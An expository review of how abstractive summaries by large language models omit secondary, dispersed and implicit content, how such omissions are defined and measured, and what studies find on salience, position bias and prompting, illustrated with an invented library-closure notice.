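# Omission of implicit and secondary content in abstractive summaries, and how it is measured

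## What counts as an omission in a summary

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text into a short one that keeps the important content. The source may be a news story, a patient's notes, a meeting transcript or a set of documents. *Review of Data-Driven Generative AI Models for Knowledge Extraction from Scientific Literature* (2024) makes the usual distinction between extractive summarisers, which copy the most important sentences unchanged, and abstractive summarisers, which write new sentences that restate the source. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally write abstractive summaries.

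An abstractive summary can contain something the source does not support, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out something the reader needed, which they call an omission. Most research has been on hallucinations, but clinicians who check summaries of medical records find omissions more often than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two such checks. In one, reviewers of 147 AI-written chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. In the other, 47% of emergency-department summaries written by GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The gap is much larger in the first check, and some of that difference may come from what each group of reviewers thought a summary should contain.

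A summary has to leave content out. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a "reductive transformation" of a source, which shortens it by selecting or generalising content according to what is important. Missing content is therefore an omission only relative to some standard of what the summary should have contained. Researchers have used at least four such standards, and they give different results even for a very short text.

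### A library closure

Here is such a text, an invented notice about a council decision:

> The council voted 6–3 to close Mill Street library in June. The building needs £400,000 of repairs. Closure will save £90,000 a year, provided that the site is sold by December. Two of the three members who voted against represent the library's ward. The nearest other library is four miles away. The bus that linked the two was withdrawn in March.

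A key fact is a short statement that carries one piece of information and matters enough to belong in the summary. A reasonable list for this notice would be:

- F1: The council voted 6–3 to close the library in June.
- F2: The building needs £400,000 of repairs.
- F3: Closure should save £90,000 a year.
- F4: The saving depends on a sale of the site by December.
- F5: There is local opposition: two of the three members who voted against represent the library's ward.
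- F6: Residents without a car lose practical access to a library.

F6 is not stated in the notice. A reader infers it from the closure, the four miles, the lost bus and ordinary knowledge about who depends on buses. Someone else could easily have listed the distance and the bus as two separate facts and left F6 out.

Now take three summaries. Their wording stays close to the source so that they differ only in content.

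- A: "The council voted 6–3 to close Mill Street library in June. The building needs £400,000 of repairs."
- B: Summary A, plus "Closure will save £90,000 a year."
- C: Summary A, plus "Residents without a car will have no practical way to reach a library."

### Precision, recall and entailment

The two scores that researchers most often give a summary are based on precision and recall, which come from research on search engines. Precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant results that the search found. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) adapts these measures to summaries, treating precision as consistency with the source and recall as coverage of the source's important content. The two scores are now commonly called faithfulness, the share of a summary's content that the source supports, and completeness, the share of the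 key facts that the summary conveys.

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give an example of a summary whose faithfulness and completeness differ widely. Only one of its three sentences is free of factual errors, so its faithfulness is 33%, but it conveys three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Two of its sentences match key facts, so at least one sentence that counts towards completeness contains an error. The opposite case, a faithful but incomplete summary, is easier to overlook. A summary of one true sentence is perfectly faithful, whatever it leaves out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that a fully supported summary can still lack a decision, qualification, quantity or condition on which the source's meaning depends.

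Both scores rest on entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. "The council voted 6–3 to close the library" entails "Most of the votes were for closure", but not the reverse, since a 5–4 vote would also make the second sentence true. A checker judges faithfulness by asking whether the source entails each statement in the summary, and completeness by asking whether the summary entails each key fact. Language researchers usually relax the definition to require only that a typical reader of the first text would conclude that the second is most likely true. F6 needs this relaxed definition because the notice does not strictly guarantee it. A fit resident could cycle four miles, and a neighbour might offer a lift, but most readers would still accept F6.

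There is an awkward difference between the two scores. The statements to check for faithfulness are sitting there in the summary. For completeness, somebody has to supply the list. As Lin and colleagues put it, an omission detector has no fixed set of claims to verify, so it needs two judgements about each piece of the source: whether it is salient (belongs in the summary) and whether the summary covers it. Their detector for hospital records writes this as

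$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \operatorname{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0 \}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sentences in the record and $\hat{B}$ is the machine-written summary. The function $f_{\text{sal}}$ estimates the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content, and $f_{\text{cov}}$ is 0 when that content is absent from the summary. The candidate omissions are the $K$ most salient sentences, minus any that the summary covers. Karkehabadi and colleagues address only coverage. Their method tests whether a summary depends on one designated fact, but it does not select that fact.

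How much a summary omits also depends on how coverage is defined. Lin and colleagues grade coverage of each source sentence as absent, indirect or direct, where "indirect" means that the sentence supports a claim in the summary but adds a value, a time or a method that the summary lacks. They had an LLM apply this scale to 2.9 million sentences of hospital notes and the summaries that clinicians had written from them. It marked 5.9% of the sentences as directly included and 30.5% as indirectly related. The clinicians therefore left out about 94% of the sentences if only direct inclusion counts as coverage, or about 64% if indirect coverage counts too.

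### Four standards

One common standard for identifying omissions is a human-written summary of the same source, called the reference summary. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) define an omission as content that is in the reference but not in the machine's summary. In their example, Adam and Karen are discussing their friend May. According to the reference, both are worried that May suffers from depression, and Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. According to the machine's summary, May is depressed, Karen suggested a specialist but May doesn't want one, and Karen will call her friend. Adam, the worry, and the friend's profession are labeled as omissions.

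But the reference also leaves out May's refusal to see a specialist, which is arguably why Karen is calling anyone. If the machine's summary were the reference, the human summary would be the one with an omission. The example also uses a strict standard of coverage, since the machine's summary mentions the friend and leaves out only the word "psychologist". On the three-step scale for hospital notes, that line would probably count as indirectly covered.

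What counts as an omission depends on the reference summary. Scialom and colleagues compare automatic scores with human ratings of the same news summaries. The scoring method BERTScore had an average correlation with the ratings of 0.23 when it used eleven references per article, and 0.12 when it used one. Sparck Jones had already doubted that the human summary is necessarily the best available standard. In the library case, if the council's press officer writes the reference and leaves out the December condition, its absence from a machine summary can't be counted as an omission.

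A list of key facts avoids some of this because it specifies what the summary should convey. Song and colleagues describe a key fact as a concise sentence with one piece of key information and at most two or three entities. They prefer that people write the list, since priorities differ between fields such as medicine and sales. Where no human list exists, a program can derive one from the reference summary, though it will lack whatever the reference missed, or an LLM can extract one. In *UniSumEval* (2024), several LLMs propose facts, and people then check that each one is significant, correct and relevant. This check works well for removing bad entries, but it cannot add F6 to the list if none of the models proposed it.

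The most demanding standard counts anything the source establishes but the summary leaves out as an omission. SummaQA, an earlier scoring method by some of the QuestEval team, comes close to this standard. A program generates questions from the source, and the summary is scored on how many can be answered from it, with every question counting equally. For the library notice, the month in which the bus stopped would count as much as the vote. Every real summary falls far short of this standard, and human raters don't seem to mind. Scialom and colleagues classed such questions as important if a human summary would probably answer them. The more important questions a summary left unanswered, the lower people rated its relevance (a correlation of −0.34). Answering more of the unimportant ones was not associated with higher ratings (−0.06). They then weighted each question by its predicted importance,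 but this raised the correlation with relevance ratings only from 0.375 to 0.392, and it again uses human summaries to decide what matters. The questions are also built from names and nouns in the source, so they are poorly suited to detecting the omission of anything like F6. Taken literally, the standard also has no limit, because a source implies endless facts. The notice, for example, also establishes that fewer than seven members voted for closure.

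The remaining standard is the decision a reader would make. Sparck Jones imagined a service that sends librarians summaries of book reviews. Strictly speaking, those summaries are good if the librarians buy the same books they would have bought after reading the full reviews. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, object that summarisers usually judge relevance from the text alone, so a summary meant for assessing the risk of pancreatic cancer can include a knee injury. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, similarly define the fidelity of a compressed financial document as preserving the investment judgement that the original supports, and they measure it by comparing the decisions a model makes from each text.

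Under this standard, which library facts a summary should include depends on the reader. A finance officer deciding whether to budget for an extra £90,000 needs F4 but not F6. A resident without a car who is deciding whether to object needs F6 most. The standard's weakness is that it requires knowing the decision in advance, and people often write summaries before anyone has specified how they will be used.

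The dependence on the reader affects the other standards too, because whoever writes a reference or a list has some reader in mind. Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp. Scialom and colleagues note that the buyer and the seller may want different things from the same contract. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, turns the idea into a formula. Treat a text as a collection of small units of meaning $\omega_i$. Let $d_i$ be the weight of a unit in the source and $k_i$ its weight in what the reader already knows. The importance of the unit is then

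$$P(\omega_i) = \frac{1}{C} \cdot \frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each consideration counts, and $C$ makes the values sum to one. Suppose both exponents are 1, and the repair bill and the lost bus have equal weight in the notice. For someone who used to ride that bus, its withdrawal might be four times as familiar as the repair bill, and then the repair bill is four times as important to include. For a newcomer who knows neither, the two are level. When many units end up with similar values, many different summaries are equally good. One limitation matters for omissions: if $d_i$ is simply frequency, which is one of the readings Peyrard offers, then a condition that takes up half a sentence gets a low value however much depends on it.

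### Secondary, dispersed and implicit content

Three properties make content easy to lose, and it helps to keep them apart because a single fact can have any combination of them.

Secondary content is less prominent than the main point. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers how a model ranks content by requesting summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and checking what each one keeps. It assumes that a well-behaved model drops the least important content first. But content can be important without being prominent. Sparck Jones wrote that importance covers "what is essential as well as what is salient". F4, for example, is a subordinate clause, but the whole saving depends on it.

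*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) separates how much information a task requires (its scope) from how hard that information is to find (its dispersion). For example, a reader can find New York's population in one snippet of an encyclopaedia article, but needs at least two snippets from different places to work out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy. Summarising a book is high in both scope and dispersion, because the key details are spread throughout the text and mixed with irrelevant material.

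*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measures dispersion as the fraction of all the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. The evidence for F4 is one sentence, so its dispersion is 0. The evidence for F6 is the opening sentence and the last two, with all the other text in between, so its dispersion is 1, the maximum. The measure describes layout, and it only starts to matter in long sources, since three sentences are easy to find in a 61-word notice. The documents in this study run from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the evidence for a typical question takes up 0.66% of the text.

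Implicit content is content that the source supports but no passage states. Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025) use entailment to define it in *Beyond Paraphrasing*. A summary passage is a paraphrase if it and a source passage entail each other. It is a generalisation if the source passage entails it but not the reverse, and it describes the same event in broader terms. It is a conclusion if it adds something that the source never mentions but that follows from the source. In their example, the source reports that investigators are trying to work out what led to some deaths, and the conclusion is "Mystery surrounds the death of two brothers". F6 is a conclusion in this sense.

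Some implicit content is harder to infer than the rest. Qin and colleagues measure this as depth, the number of dependent steps between evidence and answer. A fact that a reader can look up directly has depth one, and F6 has depth two if a single inference joins the three lookups. The measure is rough, since two LLMs that reconstructed the steps for the same 6,550 questions agreed on the depth in 65.6% of cases.

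In the library notice, F4 is secondary but neither dispersed nor implicit. F6 is dispersed and implicit, and whether it is secondary depends on who is reading. A worry that five speakers each raise once during a long meeting would be dispersed but not implicit, and it might well be the main point. Questions that were moderately high on scope, dispersion and depth together gave models more trouble than questions that were extreme on only one, so combinations seem to be harder for models than single extremes.

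### When the reader can fill the gap

A summary can omit some implications without being at fault. In *Conveying Implicit Content in Narrative Summaries* (1984), Cook, Lehnert and McDonald argued that a summary should leave out whatever its audience can infer, which they called conceptual ellipsis. In their test story, John and Mike compete for one job at IBM. John gets it, and Mike starts a firm that does well. John later asks Mike for a job, and Mike turns him down.

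Their program, Precis, could describe the opening competition in three ways. The fullest version gives both men's wishes and both outcomes. A shorter one gives both wishes but only one outcome, that IBM hired John. The shortest is "Mike wanted to work for IBM, but they hired John." It leaves out that John wanted the job and that Mike didn't get it, yet Cook and colleagues judged it probably the best of the three. They thought a summary that spelled out every inference would sound as if it came from someone from a different society who had no common sense about this one.

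A summary can leave out implied content only if it gives the reader a cue to infer it. In the shortest version, the cue is the word "but", which signals that the two men's goals were incompatible. The middle version reads a little oddly to anyone who doesn't know the story, because nothing in it indicates that there was only one job. Adding "only" would fix this, as in "they *only* hired John".

The ellipsis works here because the premises are in the sentence. More generally, readers must be able to draw the inference from the summary and what they already know. Support in the source doesn't help someone who never sees it. Someone who learns only that Mill Street library will close in June cannot infer F6, because the summaryors omits the distance and the lost bus as well as the conclusion, though a resident who used to take that bus will infer it at once. Sparck Jones warned against assuming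 that the readers of a summary know as much as the readers for whom the source was written.

Omitting a condition is worse, because the reader doesn't notice that anything is missing. If a summary says that closure will save £90,000 a year but leaves out that this depends on a sale by December, readers will naturally assume the money will be saved. Conceptual ellipsis is safe only when the audience's default assumption is correct, and writers include conditions because that assumption would be wrong.

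Zeweniuk and colleagues say that a summary sometimes has to state a conclusion rather than rely on the reader to infer it. They examined 45 human-written summaries of news and reviews, and found that between 10% and 16% of the passages were conclusions, depending on the dataset. The sample is small and one annotator did most of the work, but it suggests that people state conclusions fairly routinely.

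The definition of completeness has the same problem. *UniSumEval* counts a key fact as conveyed if it can be inferred from the summary, but what can be inferred depends on the reader. An annotator who has just read the notice knows about the bus, and may credit a summary with F6 when its actual readers would not infer it. Cook and colleagues encountered this problem in 1984. Precis could produce all three versions of the IBM story but had no general way to choose between them, and they suspected there might be no reasonable way to choose without knowing the summary's purpose and what its audience could infer.

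## How language models choose what to keep

A word limit forces a summariser to rank content, because words used for one point can't be used for another. In the library notice, the sentence about the vote is 11 words long, too long for a 10-word summary. A 20-word summary can fit the vote and the repair bill but nothing else. At 25 words, a writer who keeps the notice's wording can include the vote and the saving, plus either the repair bill or the saving's December condition, but not both. The condition takes eight words and the repair bill takes six, so qualifying a point can take more words than adding a new one. Shortening the condition to "if the site sells by December" saves two words, but the trade-off remains.

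Older extractive programs gave each sentence an explicit importance score, so anyone could look up why a sentence was missing. An LLM gives no such score, so researchers have to infer how it selects content from what it keeps as the length limit gets shorter.

### Content salience maps

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* uses a grid called a content salience map to record what models keep in their summaries. Each model wrote summaries of 10 to 200 words. The researchers then gave GPT-4o some of these summaries and asked it for questions that most documents of the same kind would answer, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested. Software grouped questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand. Next, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) answered each question from the full document and split its answer into single-fact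 claims. An entailment checker identified which of those claims each summary conveyed.

The answerability of question $q$ from summary $s$ is the share of the answer's claims that the summary entails:

$$\text{answerability}(q,s) = \frac{\left|\{k \in K_q : s \text{ entails } k\}\right|}{|K_q|}$$

Here $K_q$ is the set of claims in the answer, and the bars mean "the number of". For example, the full answer to "What will closing the library save?" has three claims: closure saves £90,000 a year, the saving depends on selling the site, and the sale must happen by December. Summary B conveys only the first, so it scores 1/3. Summaries A and C score 0.

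Each cell of the map is the average of these scores for one question and one summary length, excluding documents that don't answer the question at all.

A model treats the answer to a question as highly salient if the question still scores well with a 10-word summary, and as secondary if the score rises only at 100 words.

The method can miss some omissions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from summaries, so a topic that models leave out at every length may never get a question. F6 could easily be missed for this reason. The questions also had to suit most documents of a given type, so the map can't track a point specific to one document.

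### A stable ranking

The researchers tested 13 models, the newest from August 2024, on 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. Each model wrote five summaries of each document at each length, which let the researchers check whether its choices were stable.

Each model ranked the questions very consistently across the five runs, with an average correlation of 0.98 between runs, where 1 is a perfect match. For clinical trials, the study's topic and the condition being treated appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more.

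How often a topic appeared across the trial abstracts did not by itself predict whether models kept it. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but when one did, the summaries covered them fairly consistently. This result doesn't show whether repeating a point within one document makes a model more likely to keep it, which is closer to what Peyrard's formula describes.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, followed this up at the level of single words. They had seven models summarise 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues, at ten lengths from 10 to 100 words. A word's importance is the share of the ten summaries it appears in. About half of the scores were 0.1, meaning that the word appeared in only one summary, and 6–8% were 0.8 or higher. Names and main events scored highest, followed by supporting details, then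 background details and connecting words. In their news examples, the low-scoring words include "but", "if" and "whether". Conditions and contrasts depend on such words, so the low scores suggest that summaries may omit these too, but a summary can keep a condition and express it differently, which this measure would not detect.

The two studies disagree about model families. Zhou and colleagues found that models from the same developer resembled each other more than models of the same size did, but the salience maps showed no consistent family resemblance. This may be because Zhou and colleagues compared words and the maps compare claims, so shared habits of phrasing would make a family look more alike only in Zhou and colleagues' results.

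Zhou and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to predict each word's importance from the LLM's internal activations as it processed the source. The middle-to-late layers gave the best predictions. Probes trained on copies of the models with randomised weights scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. The copies differ only in being untrained, so the models probably learn a good part of their ranking in training. Zhou and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the summary would change, so it isn't clear that the model uses this information when it writes.

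### Agreement with people

A stable ranking could still be the wrong one for readers. The salience-map researchers therefore asked 18 experts in the four fields to rate how important each question was for a summary, from 1 to 5, and asked the models to do the same. The table shows some of the questions on which the experts' ratings, the models' ratings and the models' behaviour differ, with the behaviour rescaled to run from 1 to 5.

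| Question | What models kept | Models' own rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main intervention (clinical trials) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results (clinical trials) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison with the control group (clinical trials) | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations (clinical trials) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Broader context of the study (astrophysics) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
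| Relation to existing theories (astrophysics) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The models kept a trial's recommendations but often dropped the numbers behind them. The three physicians wanted summaries to keep the numbers and leave out the recommendations, and one commented that the implications were for the reader to decide.

Overall, what models kept correlated weakly with what experts rated as important. The correlation averaged 0.24, compared with 0.22 for randomly selected content. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.35. On clinical trials, random selection (0.31) did about as well as the models.

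Those averages combine fields with very different results. On meeting transcripts, four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The experts agreed with each other at 0.60, so these models matched an expert about as well as another expert did. In astrophysics the experts agreed with each other at only 0.16, which left little shared standard for a model to match. The clearest evidence of a mismatch is therefore from clinical trials, where experts agreed moderately (0.46) and the models shown scored lower (0.24 to 0.34). But only three physicians took part, and they rated general questions without writing any summaries, so someone who rated statistics as essential might still leave them out of a 50-word summary.

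The models' own ratings did not match their behaviour either. The correlation between the two averaged 0.33 and was 0.56 at best, so asking a model what matters is a poor way to predict what it will leave out. GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than its summaries were, with correlations of about 0.49 and 0.24 respectively on the three kinds of text for which both figures exist.

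Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, got a more favourable result from a different kind of human evidence. They used 120 web pages on which at least 12 readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes. GPT-5.4 ranked the sentences of each page by importance, and the researchers counted how many of the most-highlighted sentences were in the top fifth of its ranking.

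Readers tend to highlight early sentences and long ones, so a program that keeps the start of each page will seem to match their choices. To remove this effect, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each highlighted sentence with others of similar position and length on the same page. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the highlighted sentences and 19.9% of the comparable ones. The correction reduced the apparent agreement between readers and a program that keeps the start of the page from 0.097 to 0.003. The average difference in keeping rates was 0.196 for GPT-5.4 and 0.088 for a word-counting method from 1958.

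The kept fifth had room for all the highlighted sentences, but 38.4% is not as low as it may look, because readers also disagree with each other. The researchers took one reader's highlights per page, cut them to the same length, and scored them against the other readers' highlights. On the 92 pages where this was possible, the single reader scored 0.182 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.184. A current model can evidently predict what a group of readers will mark about as well as one of those readers can.

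Nakayashiki and Watanabe object that the earlier comparison with experts did not control for position and length. The objection is fair, and the respectable score of random selection suggests that something other than good judgement contributes to the correlations. But they don't claim to have settled the matter, because the studies differ in other ways. One used experts' ratings and the other ordinary readers' highlights. More importantly, one examined summaries and the other asked a model directly for a ranking. This difference in task may explain some of the conflict, since GPT-4o's ratings were closer to people's than its summaries were. The wording of the request also matters. Asking GPT-5.4 which sentences were important to keep gave a score of 0.158, while asking which ones a typical reader would highlight gave only 0.074.

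### Human and model summaries in 2026

The highlights study is about ranking, and a model that ranks sentences well may still write a summary with gaps. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of finished summaries. It compares human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, all run between March and May 2026. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, sets of news articles, conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

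For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers saw the human summary and five machine summaries, unlabeled and in random order. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. In pairwise comparisons derived from these rankings, the human summary beat each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT's and Claude's scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence.

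These gaps are modest on a five-point scale but consistent. They don't seem to come from models having seen the reference summaries in training. When 81 people wrote 120 new summaries under the same instructions and without AI tools, the human advantage on informativeness grew on all five datasets, for example from 0.34 to 0.43 on the science papers.

These results conflict with several earlier studies in which people liked machine summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that those studies asked for one overall preference, so fluent writing could make up for missing content. This explanation doesn't quite fit, since their own annotators also preferred the human summaries in an overall ranking. Perhaps rating informativeness first made these annotators pay more attention to content.

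Informativeness is also only a rough proxy for omission. The annotators could see the source, so a low score probably often meant that the summary left something out, but they did not list what.

### Possible causes

One possible cause of omission is training on short, human-written reference summaries. The model learns to make the words of each reference more probable. When each source has only one reference, training treats any other content from the source as a mistake, even points that another careful writer would have kept. If the council's press officer wrote all the references and never mentioned conditions, the model would learn to leave them out.

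This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on references of different lengths, or on one reference and several, and compare what they omit. The indirect evidence is mixed. The salience-map study used unusual tasks, such as summarising only the related-work section of a paper, because training data would contain few reference summaries for them. The models' rankings were still stable, so the models can't just be repeating what they learned about each type of text, though they might be applying habits learned from other summaries. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the models' word choices clustered apart from those of the human references, which suggests that the models weren't closely imitating references.

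Prompts that ask for brevity may also cause omissions. The salience-map experiment tested this by varying only the word limit, and summaries conveyed more as the limit rose. But length is not the only constraint. With 200 words to summarize clinical-trial abstracts that averaged 290, GPT-4o conveyed 81% of the claims in the answers and Llama 3.1 conveyed 71%, even though their summaries were about equally long.

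Brevity also can't explain why people do better. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, annotators found the human summaries more informative than the machine ones, even though the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources on every dataset. A word limit forces a model to leave content out, but something else determines which points it omits. The detailed instructions made little difference either. On a subset of 120 sources, the researchers replaced them with a single sentence asking for a summary, and the human summaries' win rate on informativeness was 75%, compared with 71% for the detailed prompt.

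The remaining explanation, learned preferences for certain kinds of content, has the most experimental support. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a version of the telephone game. They wrote a 195-word news article about a council's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it, such as names, dates, percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the article and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 such chains.

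On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces were kept, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names, places and the main sum of money usually remained, while supporting evidence and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. The instruction included no word limit, so the model cut more than the task required.

This design exaggerates any preference, because a slight tendency to drop percentages will eventually remove all of them if the model applies it 100 times. A single summary would lose much less. The study also used only one model and one article. The article gives the city, the council and the sum of money in its first paragraph and the survey percentages in its fourth, so the apparent preference for certain content could partly be a preference for the opening.

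Other experiments, however, find that models are more likely to keep some kinds of content than others. People who retell a story are more likely to pass on negative, social and stereotype-consistent details. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of research on how information changes as people transmit it, reports that LLMs show many of the same biases when asked to summarise the same material, and suggests that they pick these up from human writing on the internet. The probes in randomised models also suggest that training plays a role, but neither result identifies which training data is responsible.

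### Naming the missing content

If a model omits points because it ranks them too low, telling it which points matter should make it include some of them. Xu, Karim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a small model, SigExt, to predict which phrases in a source would also appear in its human-written summary. They then added the highest-scoring phrases, usually 10 to 20, to an LLM's summarization prompt.

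Human annotators checked summaries of 50 news articles and 50 chat conversations against lists of facts that the summaries should include. With the added phrases, the share of these facts in Claude Instant's summaries rose from 43.8% to 52.4% for news and from 53.6% to 63.3% for conversations. The summaries were only 4.7 words longer on average across the datasets, but a few words matter in short texts. Adjusted for length, the gain was 6.6 percentage points for news and 2.3 for conversations.

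Naming content restores some of it, which means the model could express those facts but had ranked them too low. About a third to a half of the facts were still missing. The gain also depended on how predictable the summary was. For scientific papers, whose abstracts follow a standard format, the added phrases barely changed the share of the reference's wording that Claude Instant reproduced (53.2% to 53.7%). For meetings, the share rose from 43.4% to 60.5%.

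This approach can also make summaries less faithful, as it did for Mistral-7B, one of the three LLMs, on all four datasets. When the source negated one of the listed phrases, Mistral sometimes ignored the negation and reported the opposite. Given the phrase "sold by December", such a model might write that the library site *will* be sold by December, which is worse than leaving the condition out.

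SigExt is also limited to phrases in the source, and it learns which ones are important from reference summaries. It could flag the December sale if the references in its training data tended to include such details, but it could not flag F6, because the notice has no phrase for it.

A model can also be prompted to identify the important content itself. Liu and colleagues had the 2026 models list the three to five most important claims in a source before writing, and the human win rate on informativeness fell from 71% to 66%. When the models instead reviewed their own drafts for omitted key claims and other faults, it fell only to 69%. With 120 sources, even these small differences could partly be noise. A model presumably selects important points using much the same priorities that caused the omissions.

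Xu and colleagues found that phrases generally worked as well as or better than whole sentences as hints. The difference was largest for meetings, where the score for word overlap with the reference summary was 42.3 with phrases and 36.2 with sentences. They think this is because the important words in such sources are scattered, so no small set of sentences covers them.

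## Why points spread across a long text are missed

Suppose the council had published the facts about the library in a 300-page meeting pack instead of a short notice. The December condition is one sentence on page 150. The closure is on page 4, the distance to the next library is in a table on page 120, and the news about the bus is in a transport report on page 260.

A summary of the pack could omit F4 (the saving depends on a sale by December) because models make less use of the middle of long inputs. It could omit F6 (residents without a car lose access) even if the model used every page equally well, because F6 does not appear on any page and has to be inferred from three passages that each look minor. The two problems need separate evidence, because moving one passage around a document can't show whether a model can combine several.

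### Lead bias and the U-shape

Lead bias is a tendency to take summary content mainly from the start of the source. A U-shaped position effect means a model uses the start and end well and the middle poorly. Researchers first described the U-shape in question answering, where the model must find the one document containing the answer. GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*.

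Summaries are harder to test because there is no single answer to locate. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, matched summaries to their sources in two ways, using six models and ten datasets. One method was to search the source for each pair of adjacent words in a summary and count the matches in each twentieth of the source. The models' summaries drew more heavily on the beginning of the source than human reference summaries did, although the human ones also drew more on the beginning in most datasets. The distribution of matches differed significantly between model and human summaries in 51 of 55 combinations of model and dataset.

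For long sources this overstates the bias, because the models had short input limits and never received the later text. The second method therefore used only the text that fit within those limits. A program picked source sentences one at a time to increase the word overlap with the summary, and stopped when no remaining sentence would increase it. The first and last tenths of the input supplied far more of these sentences than the rest. This U-shaped pattern was clearest for medical papers and television scripts.

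News writers put the main facts first, so a summary that draws on the opening may be a good one, and matching it to the source doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong. Reordering the source separates position from importance. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) shuffled financial reports and found that GPT-4 still favoured whatever came first, although the opening was now arbitrary text.

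Researchers can reorder a set of documents without making the source incoherent. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* and found that summaries were less faithful when the important documents were in the middle. This finding is about errors, not omissions, but it suggests that models use the middle poorly even when they do write about it. Reordering the documents also changed the accuracy of a GPT-4o faithfulness checker by up to 7.8 points. Wan and colleagues recommended checking a summary against each document separately.

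Most proposed causes involve attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews work suggesting that tokens at both ends of the input receive extra attention regardless of their meaning, and that the first few tokens absorb surplus attention.

### How large the effects are

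The average effect in short texts is small. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, none longer than 4,000 tokens. They split each source into thirds and used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to measure how similar the summary was to each third. Their primacy score is the share of summaries that are clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle:

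$$\psi_{\text{pri}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left(s_{b_i} > s_{m_i} + 0.05\right)$$

Here $s_{b_i}$ and $s_{m_i}$ are the similarities of summary $i$ to the beginning and the middle of its source, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The summaries' average similarity to the source was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries counted as beginning-heavy, depending on the model and the type of text. Some of those may be good summaries of reviews that state their verdict first. The measure is also too coarse to register most omissions. For example, dropping the eight words about the December sale would hardly change a summary's similarity to a third of the source.

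Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, controlled for content by presenting the same articles in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. It summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Summaries were closer to an article when it came first, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. Articles scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher in first position than in the other two, which did not differ from each other. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores.

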